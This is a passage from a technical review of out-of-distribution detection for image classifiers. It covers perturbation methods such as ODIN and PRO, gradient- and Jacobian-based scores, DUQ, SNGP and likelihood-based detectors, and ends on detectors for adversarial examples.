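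The advantage nearly disappears when unfamiliar images share features with the known classes. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes. It gave very similar logits to an apple, from one of those classes, and a red pepper, from a held-out class. For both images, the second and third largest logits were close to the top one. On all 20 held-out classes, tuned ODIN lowered FPR95 only from the softmax score's 84.1% to 81.1%, and raised AUROC by 1.2 points. With a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, FPR95 went from 81.8% to 81.4%. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell further, from 57.1% to 47.2%, though AUROC rose by less than a point.

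### PRO: searching for the lowest confidence nearby

Chen and colleagues start from the opposite observation, that small perturbations lower the confidence of unfamiliar images further than that of familiar ones. Their method, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), replaces a detection score $g$ with the lowest value it can find close to the image:

$$g^{*}(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

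The condition under the minimum limits the change to each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$. If familiar images keep their confidence and unfamiliar ones lose it, the gap between them widens. Chen and colleagues apply this minimisation to the softmax score with and without a raised temperature, to the negative entropy of the probabilities, and to a generalised form of entropy.

1. Compute $g$ for the original image and record it.
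2. Backpropagate to the pixels and move each one by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers $g$.
3. Compute $g$ for the new image and record it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the image has moved $K$ times, then return the lowest recorded value.

Each move is ODIN's shift with the sign reversed. The formula keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, but the algorithm moves pixels by $\varepsilon$ every time without enforcing that limit, so a pixel may end up as far as $K\varepsilon$ away after $K$ moves. For the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues give $\varepsilon=0.0003$ and $K=3$ as example settings, with pixel values normalised. With these settings, PRO takes four forward passes and three backward passes, while ODIN takes two forward and one backward. They choose both settings on the benchmark's validation data, so PRO shares some of ODIN's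 tuning problem.

Keeping the lowest value matters because a step meant to lower the score can raise it. Chen and colleagues saw this for a large portion of unfamiliar images when the step was large. This can happen when the predicted class changes. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the softmax score is 0.67. Lowering the first logit by 1 gives (1, 1, 0) and a score of 0.42. Lowering the same logit by 1 again gives (0, 1, 0), and the score rises to 0.58 because a different class now has the highest logit. Images with small margins reach this point sooner.

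The main evidence for PRO's premise is a plot from a CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness, in which one perturbation step changed the softmax scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so PRO doesn't depend on robust training.

Chen and colleagues also mapped several scores along two random directions around four familiar and four unfamiliar images. The softmax score varied less around the familiar images, and it was generally more stable than the energy score. They suggest that this is because the energy score is less directly connected to the training loss. A simpler explanation is that the softmax score saturates. As confidence grows, its gradient approaches zero, whereas the gradient of the energy score, $\sum_j p_j\nabla_x f_j$, approaches the gradient of the top logit.

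### A bound for adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training fits a network to perturbed inputs that make its loss as large as possible. Chen and colleagues argue that it should help PRO, because it limits how far the confidence of familiar images can fall. Suppose the worst-case cross-entropy loss within the allowed perturbation, averaged over familiar inputs, stays below some value $\mathcal{E}$. If the top probability $p_{\max}$ is the true label's, the loss is $-\log p_{\max}$, so the average of the lowest $\log p_{\max}$ exceeds $-\mathcal{E}$. Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of an exponential to the exponential of an average, then gives

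$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon}p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Big]>e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

A worst-case loss of 0.5 guarantees an average lowest confidence above 0.61, but at a loss of 2.3 the guarantee drops to 0.10, which a ten-class softmax always reaches.

The proof assumes that the top probability belongs to the true label, which is false for every misclassified image. The bound still holds without this assumption because the top probability is never smaller than the true label's, so an upper limit on the true label's loss also sets a lower limit on the top probability.

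A more serious weakness is that the bound covers only familiar inputs, while PRO works only if the scores of unfamiliar inputs fall further. Chen and colleagues argue only that training never encouraged the network to be robust to unfamiliar inputs, and they rely on the plots for confirmation. The bound also assumes that the network has a low loss under the worst perturbation of a given size, which is doubtful for most of the robust networks they tested. They took these mainly from a public ranking of networks that withstand common corruptions, and a network can withstand those without meeting this assumption.

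### Less stable scores with more classes

PRO worked best on CIFAR-10 and helped less as the number of classes grew. To find out why, Chen and colleagues applied the same step, $\varepsilon=0.001$, to familiar images on networks with different numbers of classes. The softmax scores of the CIFAR-10 network hardly changed, but the shifts grew with the number of classes. On ImageNet, the scores of many familiar images still hardly changed, but those of a notable portion fell considerably, bringing them closer to the scores of unfamiliar images.

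Chen and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the model, and saturation may be part of the reason. A network with more classes to separate usually makes more mistakes and assigns more probability to classes other than the predicted one. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet, for example, had a test error of 4.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on CIFAR-100. If confidence on familiar images is lower, the weights in the gradient are larger and the scores of those images move further.

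Image size is another possible cause on ImageNet. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, so changing every value by the same $\varepsilon$ can change the output much more. Image size can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size.

### How both observations can hold

The ODIN paper found that familiar images respond more strongly, while the PRO paper found that unfamiliar ones do. A single pair of images can show both results. Suppose the familiar image again has logits (8, 1, 0) and the unfamiliar one (2, 1, 0), and that a step changes only the top logit, by 0.6 for the familiar image and 0.3 for the unfamiliar one. The top logit then changes twice as much for the familiar image, which agrees with the ODIN paper's measurements at high temperature.

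| Score | No step | Step that raises confidence | Step that lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=1$, softmax score, familiar | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| $T=1$, softmax score, unfamiliar | 0.665 | 0.728 | 0.595 |
| Gap at $T=1$ | 0.334 | 0.271 | 0.402 |
| $T=1000$, top logit minus mean, familiar | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| $T=1000$, top logit minus mean, unfamiliar | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Gap at $T=1000$ | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

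At $T=1$ the familiar image's score is saturated and only the unfamiliar image's score changes visibly, so lowering the confidence widens the gap. At $T=1000$ the familiar image's steeper margin affects the score, so raising the confidence widens the gap instead. Chen and colleagues object that ODIN's step raises false confidence on near-OOD images but leaves the already high confidence on familiar images unchanged. The table supports this objection at $T=1$ but not at $T=1000$.

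This explains the averages, but not why both methods improve detection. A wider average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking, which depends on how the step reorders images with similar scores. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a softmax score of 0.8, and the score is steeper around the familiar one. At either temperature, a small step that raises the scores then ranks the familiar image higher, while one that lowers them ranks it lower. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images had steeper scores than unfamiliar images with equal scores, even at $T=1$, so PRO's downward step should on average have harmed detection on their networks. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that PRO improves detection on CIFAR-10, even in a version that uses $T=1000$, where saturation has no effect.

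The two papers use different networks, unfamiliar images and numbers of steps, and any of these differences could be the cause. Chen and colleagues compare all familiar images with all unfamiliar ones, whatever their initial confidence, so their plots can't identify the cause. Repeating Liang and colleagues' equal-score comparison on the networks Chen and colleagues used would be a direct test.

A related experiment suggests that perturbations may reveal little once confidence is held fixed. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, blur and noise, and recorded how far the logits moved. They proved that this movement can add information about whether a prediction is correct only if it tends to differ between correct and incorrect predictions that have the same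 original logits.

In 84 runs on ordinary test images, one study grouped images by margin and checked whether the movement of the logits under mild image changes separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 51.5%, close to chance. However, these changes don't follow the gradient, and detecting mistakes on familiar images is a different task from detecting unfamiliar images.

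Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on unfamiliar images. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same under the six changes with how little the confidence shifts. On photographs of house numbers, it had an AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 89.0% for the softmax score. On CIFAR-100, it had 84.4%, compared with 85.3% for softmax. Using only the noise raised the consistency score's AUROC to 91.0% on house numbers, which they had not predicted, but on CIFAR-100 it was 84.6%, still below the softmax score.

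### Skin images and a much larger perturbation

A perturbation that makes the softmax score much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs can still help a detector that uses earlier layers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021), Kim, Tadesse and colleagues trained a DenseNet to classify skin diseases from dermoscopic images, which doctors take with a magnifying instrument. As unfamiliar inputs, they tested ordinary photographs from phones and digital cameras, and dermoscopic images of two diseases that they had left out of training.

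Their detector, subset scanning, compares a layer's activations with those for training images and searches for the group of units whose values are jointly the most unusual. Before scanning, they perturbed the images with a variant of ODIN called ODIN-low. They defined it by the temperature and $\varepsilon$ at which the softmax score was worst at detecting unfamiliar images, rather than as a downward step. This gave $T=2$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a softmax AUROC of 50%. Choosing the values this way requires examples of unfamiliar images. The $\varepsilon$ is also a thousand times the 0.0002 they used for ordinary ODIN on the dermoscopic images, so a first-order expansion is unlikely to describe its effect.

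The table gives AUROC in percent. Dermatofibroma and vascular lesions are the two omitted diseases.

| Detector | Phone and camera photographs | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 74.4 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | 74.5 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Subset scanning, first layer | 41.6 | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Subset scanning, first layer, with ODIN-low | 85.4 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
| Subset scanning, all layers, with ODIN-low | 91.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 |

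The perturbation more than doubled the first layer's AUROC for images taken with different equipment, but for the unknown diseases it left the detector below chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. Ordinary ODIN also did worse than the softmax score on both diseases.

This resembles the difference between new styles and new classes that Hsu and colleagues found on DomainNet. Among the styles they tested, ODIN's advantage over the softmax score was largest for quick line drawings of known classes, where ODIN's AUROC was 96.4% and the softmax score's was 78.8%. In a clinic, ODIN-low might therefore flag a photograph from an unfamiliar camera but accept one showing a disease the classifier has never learned.

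## Input gradients and Jacobians as detection scores

ODIN and PRO nudge the image and run the network again. A cheaper detector can stop after the first backward pass and use the size of the gradient itself as the score. In its simplest form, it takes the logit of the predicted class $\hat y$ and computes

$$s(x)=-\lVert\nabla_x f_{\hat y}(x)\rVert_2$$

The minus sign means that images with small gradients count as familiar. This is an assumption, and ODIN's measurements at high temperature suggest the opposite. A broader version, $-\lVert J(x)\rVert_F$, uses the whole Jacobian to cover all classes. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class (10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet), but backpropagating a few random combinations of the outputs is enough to estimate it.

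### How much the Jacobian norm adds to confidence

The Jacobian of the probabilities depends heavily on the softmax. Novak and colleagues derive an approximation for it, assuming that all logits have input gradients of about the same length $\sqrt M$ and ignoring any overlap between their directions. If one of $N$ classes has probability $p$ and the others share the rest equally, then

$$\lVert J\rVert_F\approx\frac{\sqrt M}{N-1}\,(1-p)\sqrt{N^2p^2+N-2}$$

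With ten classes, the norm is about $0.32\sqrt M$ at a confidence of 0.5, $0.10\sqrt M$ at 0.9 and $0.011\sqrt M$ at 0.99. In this range it falls steadily as confidence rises, so ranking images by Jacobian norm, smallest first, gives the same order as ranking them by softmax score, highest first. The norm can add information only if the steepness of the logits, which the formula treats as constant, differs between familiar and unfamiliar images.

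Novak and colleagues also compared the norm with the loss on individual test images. The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, as the formula predicts for confident mistakes. A detector based on this norm would therefore miss the silent failures that Hendrycks and Gimpel worried about.

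### Sensitivity near and away from the training digits

Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network 128 times and averaged its sensitivity along the loops through input space described in the first section. Sensitivity was lower near training digits. They also compared loops through three digits of different classes with loops through three examples of the same digit.

The Jacobian norm between the training digits was higher when the digits came from different classes, since blends of such digits look less like real ones. The norm stayed roughly constant along loops in random positions.

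Softmax saturation could explain part of the drop near training digits, since a network is usually confident about the digits it has fitted. But Novak and colleagues also counted transitions between linear regions along the path, which occur when a unit switches on or off. This count doesn't involve the softmax, and it also fell near the training digits.

The experiment was part of a study of generalisation and did not test detection. The study's main finding was that, among thousands of networks that fitted their training data perfectly, those with smaller Jacobian norms on test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The experiment used the loops to compare digits the network had already fitted with blends and random points, rather than new images from the training distribution with realistic images from outside it.

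### Far from the data, a ReLU network is linear

Low sensitivity also occurs very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$, on each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on,

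$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$$

The Jacobian of the logits is now fixed at $V$, while the differences between logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, provided that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. Identical rows would be unusual in a trained network.

A network with one input and two classes shows the effect. Let $f_1=\max(0,x)$ and $f_2=\max(0,-x)$, and suppose all the training data lie between −2 and 2.

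| Quantity | $x=2$ | $x=10$ | $x=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.99995 | 1 to 43 decimal places |
| Jacobian norm of the logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jacobian norm of the probabilities | 0.15 | 0.00006 | about $5\times10^{-44}$ |
| Margin divided by its slope | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The logit Jacobian is the same at all three points. The probability Jacobian makes $x=100$ look by far the most familiar, although that point is 50 times further out than any training example.

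The last row estimates the distance to the decision boundary. *TriScore* (2026) includes a score of this type, the squared margin divided by the squared gradient norm. It computes this score from a layer's features instead of the pixels and combines it with two other scores. Across the choices of layer, the combined detector's AUROC ranged from 79.7% to 80.5% on clean images and from 62.1% to 64.1% in adversarial tests. In the one-input example, a detector that treats distance from the boundary as a sign of familiarity would be even more wrong as $x$ grows.

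Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and so $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. The theorem still shows that low sensitivity alone doesn't prove an input is familiar. They also prove that a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose outputs depend on distances to the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once an input is far enough from every example.

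### Feature collapse and the gradient penalty in DUQ

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, puts an RBF output on a deep network. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, a running average of the features of its training examples, and the network scores an input by how close its features $h(x)$ are to it:

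$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x)-e_c\rVert_2^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets the distance at which the score fades. The largest $K_c$ gives both the predicted class and the detection score. If the features are far from every centroid, all the scores are close to zero, which can't happen with a softmax.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. In *feature collapse*, the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as known classes, and no distance computed from those features can separate them. Ordinary training allows this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of zero, where the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A perfectly accurate classifier can ignore $x_2$ and treat (1, 1000) exactly like (1,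 0). Whether it should depends on the application. An extreme $x_2$ matters if it is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature of a distant planet.

DUQ discourages collapse by adding a gradient penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert_2^2-1\right)^2$$

The penalty pushes the gradient norm towards 1 from both sides. A one-sided penalty that only limits large gradients would accept a constant function, which gives every input the same output. In a two-dimensional test, the network stayed confident far from the data with no penalty or a one-sided penalty, but not with the two-sided one. DUQ constrains sensitivity during training, so it doesn't need a backward pass at test time.

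With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network's AUROC was between the two, at 90.6%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by how well the score separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar validation images, so they didn't need OOD examples as ODIN does. The penalty made little difference with clothing images as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data. AUROC was 94.8% without it, 95.5% at the best setting and 93.4% at the strongest.

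It isn't clear why the penalty works. It fixes the size of only one gradient, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still be insensitive to every change at right angles to that gradient. For a CIFAR image, that leaves 3,071 of 3,072 directions unconstrained at each point. The penalty also makes training harder. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, and gives the gradient penalty as the suspected cause. Training succeeded with careful tuning after spectral normalisation, the method used in SNGP, replaced the penalty.

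### Distance-preserving layers in SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, a different group from the one that proposed the energy score, constrain every direction at once. They want the features to preserve distances between inputs to within fixed factors:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

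The upper limit stops tiny changes from having large effects, and the lower limit rules out feature collapse. Residual networks can satisfy both simply, because each block adds a correction to its input, $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. If $g_l$ changes by at most $\alpha<1$ times the change in its input, the block's output changes by between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ times that change. Over $B$ blocks, this gives $L_1=(1-\alpha)^B$ and $L_2=(1+\alpha)^B$. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on $g_l$ by shrinking any weight matrix whose largest singular value, the most it can stretch a vector, is too big.

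The guarantee is loose for deep networks. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, distances may shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58. It also concerns distances between pixel values, and an image of an apple can be closer in pixels to some training image than two images of dogs are to each other. Liu and colleagues argue that the two limits usually preserve meaningful differences, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics.

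The output layer of the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Liu and colleagues tested each part of SNGP separately. They report the area under the precision–recall curve as a percentage. This area depends on the proportion of OOD images and isn't comparable with AUROC.

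| Network | CIFAR-10, house numbers as OOD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100, house numbers as OOD | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian process output only | 97.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| Both (SNGP) | 99.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 80.1 |
| DUQ | 97.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.2 |

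On CIFAR-100, neither part helped alone, but together they added about four points on house numbers and almost six on the near-OOD images. This fits the feature-collapse account, in which distance-preserving features and a distance-based output depend on each other. However, Liu and colleagues used an uncertainty measure that works better for distance-aware models, which may exaggerate the lead over the ordinary network.

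According to *probly* (2026), a later method called Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the spectral normalisation but replaces the Gaussian process with a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class's features. Scoring inputs directly from their features has an advantage even when the features haven't collapsed, because, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves, the softmax and energy scores barely change if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones only in feature directions that the last layer ignores.

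### Approximate mass

A gradient norm can also describe a probability density over images instead of a class score. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read a classifier's logits as an unnormalised density:

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

At $T=1$, $\log p(x)$ is the energy score minus the constant $\log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$, which is a sum over all possible images, but it disappears on differentiation. The detection score, called *approximate mass*, is

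$$s(x)=-\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert_2$$

The gradient is used because a point of high density can still be atypical. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a very narrow peak can be high and yet contain almost no probability. Suppose a model on a line assigns 99.9% of its probability to a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation 1, and 0.1% to a spike around 10 with standard deviation 0.0001. The density at the top of the spike is about 4.0, ten times the 0.4 at 0, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the spike. The slope of the log density is 10,000 at one standard deviation from the spike's centre, compared with 1 at one standard deviation from 0. Approximate mass therefore flags the spike, which a density threshold would accept.

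Approximate mass fails at the exact top of a peak, where the gradient is zero, and in many dimensions this can reverse the ranking. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, because small deviations add up over the dimensions. The gradient norm of the log density equals the distance from the origin, so approximate mass ranks the origin as the most familiar point.

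Ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the logits, so Grathwohl and colleagues trained a Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), which learns to classify and also to give real images a higher density than images it generates. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, against 95.8% for an ordinary network, and training regularly diverged and had to be restarted. They compared it with IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model, and with Glow, a normalising flow (a generative model that turns random noise into images through an invertible function). The table gives AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10.

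| Model and score | House numbers | Blended CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax score | 93 | 77 | 85 | 62 |
| JEM, softmax score | 89 | 75 | 87 | 79 |
| JEM, density | 67 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, approximate mass | 83 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| IGEBM, density | 63 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| IGEBM, approximate mass | 84 | 65 | 55 | 66 |
| Glow, density | 5 | 51 | 55 | 57 |
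| Glow, approximate mass | 95 | 27 | 46 | 29 |

For JEM, approximate mass beat the density on all four datasets, but it beat the same model's softmax score only on blended images. For IGEBM, it did worse than the density on two of the four datasets, although Grathwohl and colleagues write that it greatly outperforms density for both energy-based models. For Glow, approximate mass detected house numbers well and did worse than chance on everything else. On images whose pixels were all zero, its AUROC was 75% for JEM and 0% for IGEBM, a kind of failure we would expect from the example of the origin.

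### Local intrinsic dimension in generative models

Glow's AUROC of 5% on house numbers means it almost always gave them a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, even though such models never generate house numbers. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this with the narrow-peak argument and use the Jacobian to measure how narrow the peak is.

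A flow turns a noise vector $z$ into an image $x$, and its log density is

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)-\sum_i\log\sigma_i$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the noise and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the flow's Jacobian at $z$. They say how far the flow stretches the noise in each direction. A direction that the flow squashes almost flat has a tiny $\sigma_i$, which raises the density. Kamkari and colleagues count the directions that it doesn't squash:

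$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\text{number of } \sigma_i \text{ greater than } \tau$$

The *local intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which an image can vary while remaining plausible under the model. The value of $\tau$ is set using training images alone. In three dimensions, familiar data might form a thin sheet, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.0001, and unfamiliar data might form a thread, with standard deviations of 0.0001, 1 and 0.0001. Even if the model gives the thread only 0.1% of the probability, the density at the thread's centre is ten times that at the sheet's centre. The local intrinsic dimension still distinguishes them, since it is 2 for the sheet and only 1 for the thread.

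The detector flags an image if its density is below a threshold, as usual, and also if its density is above that threshold but its local intrinsic dimension is below a second one. Kamkari and colleagues apply the same rule to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They estimate the dimension from the model's gradients of the log density at slightly noisy copies of the image. They also retest approximate mass on the same models. The table gives AUROC in percent.

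| Training data, OOD data | Flow, density | Flow, approximate mass | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, density | Diffusion, approximate mass | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | 7.3 | 51.6 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 7.5 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 6.3 | 72.2 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 88.3 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 39.1 | 43.3 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 71.6 | 64.8 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 20.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 12.0 | 99.6 |

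The second threshold fixes the worst failures without making detection worse where density already worked. Approximate mass helps detect house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but it falls far below chance when the datasets are swapped, so no fixed sign for the gradient norm would work in both cases.

The figures for two thresholds are somewhat optimistic because, at each false-positive rate, they use the pair that catches the most OOD images. An operator couldn't identify that pair without having OOD images. The method also depends on unfamiliar images being simpler than the training data, and none of these comparisons is between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are about equally complex.

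*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures how the Jacobian changes as well as its size. It compares the Jacobian's effect on the same random vectors at successive steps along the continuous path between image and noise. The hypothesis is that the direction of these effects stays the same for familiar images but changes abruptly for unfamiliar ones.

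Combining several measurements also has a theoretical motivation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that any single score has blind spots, except in degenerate cases. Shifting probability between images with the same score changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores, so the score can't reveal the shift. The same construction works for a pair of scores, so adding the intrinsic dimension to the density removes one known blind spot but can't remove them all.

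## Detecting adversarial examples by noise and input squeezing

Blind spots of the kind that Jaziri and colleagues describe matter most when someone is looking for them. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, define it by two conditions. If the network $g$ classifies the image $x$ correctly, then $x'$ is an adversarial version of it when

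$$g(x')\neq g(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

The distance $\Delta$ can be the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean distance or the number of changed pixels. The limit $\varepsilon$ is a proxy for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing.

For an OOD image such as the apple, none of the CIFAR-10 network's ten labels is correct. An adversarial photograph of a dog starts from a familiar image and still shows a dog, so one of the labels is correct, but the network misses it. Adversarial images are also made deliberately. AUROC and FPR95 average over a fixed set of images, but an attacker can keep trying until one image evades the detector.

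The detectors in this section all rely on the idea that if a tiny change produced the wrong answer, another small change may undo it, whereas the evidence for a correct answer should be spread over the whole image. In one test in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), the distance from an adversarial image to its original averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the training or test data. This supports the idea, because it makes a random disturbance more likely to push the prediction back towards the original class than towards another.

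### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues simplify the image and check whether the prediction survives. One of their methods reduces the number of brightness levels. With $i$ bits per colour channel, a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$q_i(v)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}$$

Rounding pixel values to three bits turns both 0.40 and 0.41 into 0.429, so a change of 0.01 disappears. But it turns 0.35 into 0.286 and 0.36 into 0.429, so the same change grows to 0.143 if it crosses a rounding boundary. Handwritten digits suit this method because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding to one bit leaves only black and white, and a change of 0.3 then can't affect the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

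The other method is smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels. It works best against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, because rounding doesn't undo those changes. For colour photographs, Xu and colleagues also use a filter that averages similar patches from a wider area.

The detector compares the softmax probabilities $p$ before and after each squeezing method $q_k$ and keeps the largest difference:

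$$s(x)=\max_k\,\lVert p(x)-p(q_k(x))\rVert_1$$

The score runs from 0 to 2, and here a high score suggests an adversarial input. If squeezing changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0), the score is 1.4. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for calibration exceeded it, then tested up to eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

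| Dataset | Threshold | Adversarial images detected | False alarms on other ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.003 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Photographs are much harder for the detector than digits, so they need a higher threshold. Squeezing hardly changes the predictions for ordinary digits, so the detector can flag very small changes. But for about one in twenty ordinary CIFAR-10 images, squeezing changes the probabilities by more than half of the possible range, and the detector has to tolerate changes smaller than that.

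The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 20.8% of the successful adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that ODIN reverses. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes than squeezing can remove. They also chose each combination of squeezing methods by how well it detected the attacks used in the test, so the results share some of ODIN's tuning problem.

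### How the logits respond to noise

Roth and colleagues add random noise to the image and watch the gaps between its logits. If the network predicts class $y$, the gap to another class $z$ is $d_z(x)=f_z(x)-f_y(x)$, which is negative because $y$ has the largest logit. Noise $\eta$ changes the gap by

$$g_z(x,\eta)=d_z(x+\eta)-d_z(x)$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test subtracts the mean change $\mu_{y,z}$ for ordinary images and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$. It averages the result over many noise samples and flags the image if any class exceeds its threshold $\tau_{y,z}$:

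$$\max_{z\neq y}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{g_z(x,\eta)-\mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right]-\tau_{y,z}\right\}\ge 0$$

Suppose a network classifies an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, with logits of 8 for cat and 6 for dog. Under noise the logits average 7 and 6.8, so the gap (dog minus cat) rises from −2 to −0.2. If the gap for ordinary cat photographs rises by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised change is (1.8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 3.2. The network still predicts a cat, but the dog logit has gained suspiciously more on the cat logit than it usually does. Roth and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where noise raised the probability of the true class but usually not enough to make it the top class, so the test can also suggest the true class.

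On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial images for a wide residual network, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. For two smaller networks, it detected 95.0% and 93.8%, with false-alarm rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On ImageNet, it detected at least 99.6% for each of five networks, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues also used the noisy logits to correct the predictions, which gave the wide network an accuracy of 92.7% on attacked images. An adversarially trained network of the same type reached only 55.2% and was also less accurate on ordinary images.

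They then tried an attack that took the noise into account. Detection with the wide network fell to 71.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. They called the remaining protection remarkably high.

### Robust to noise but easy to attack

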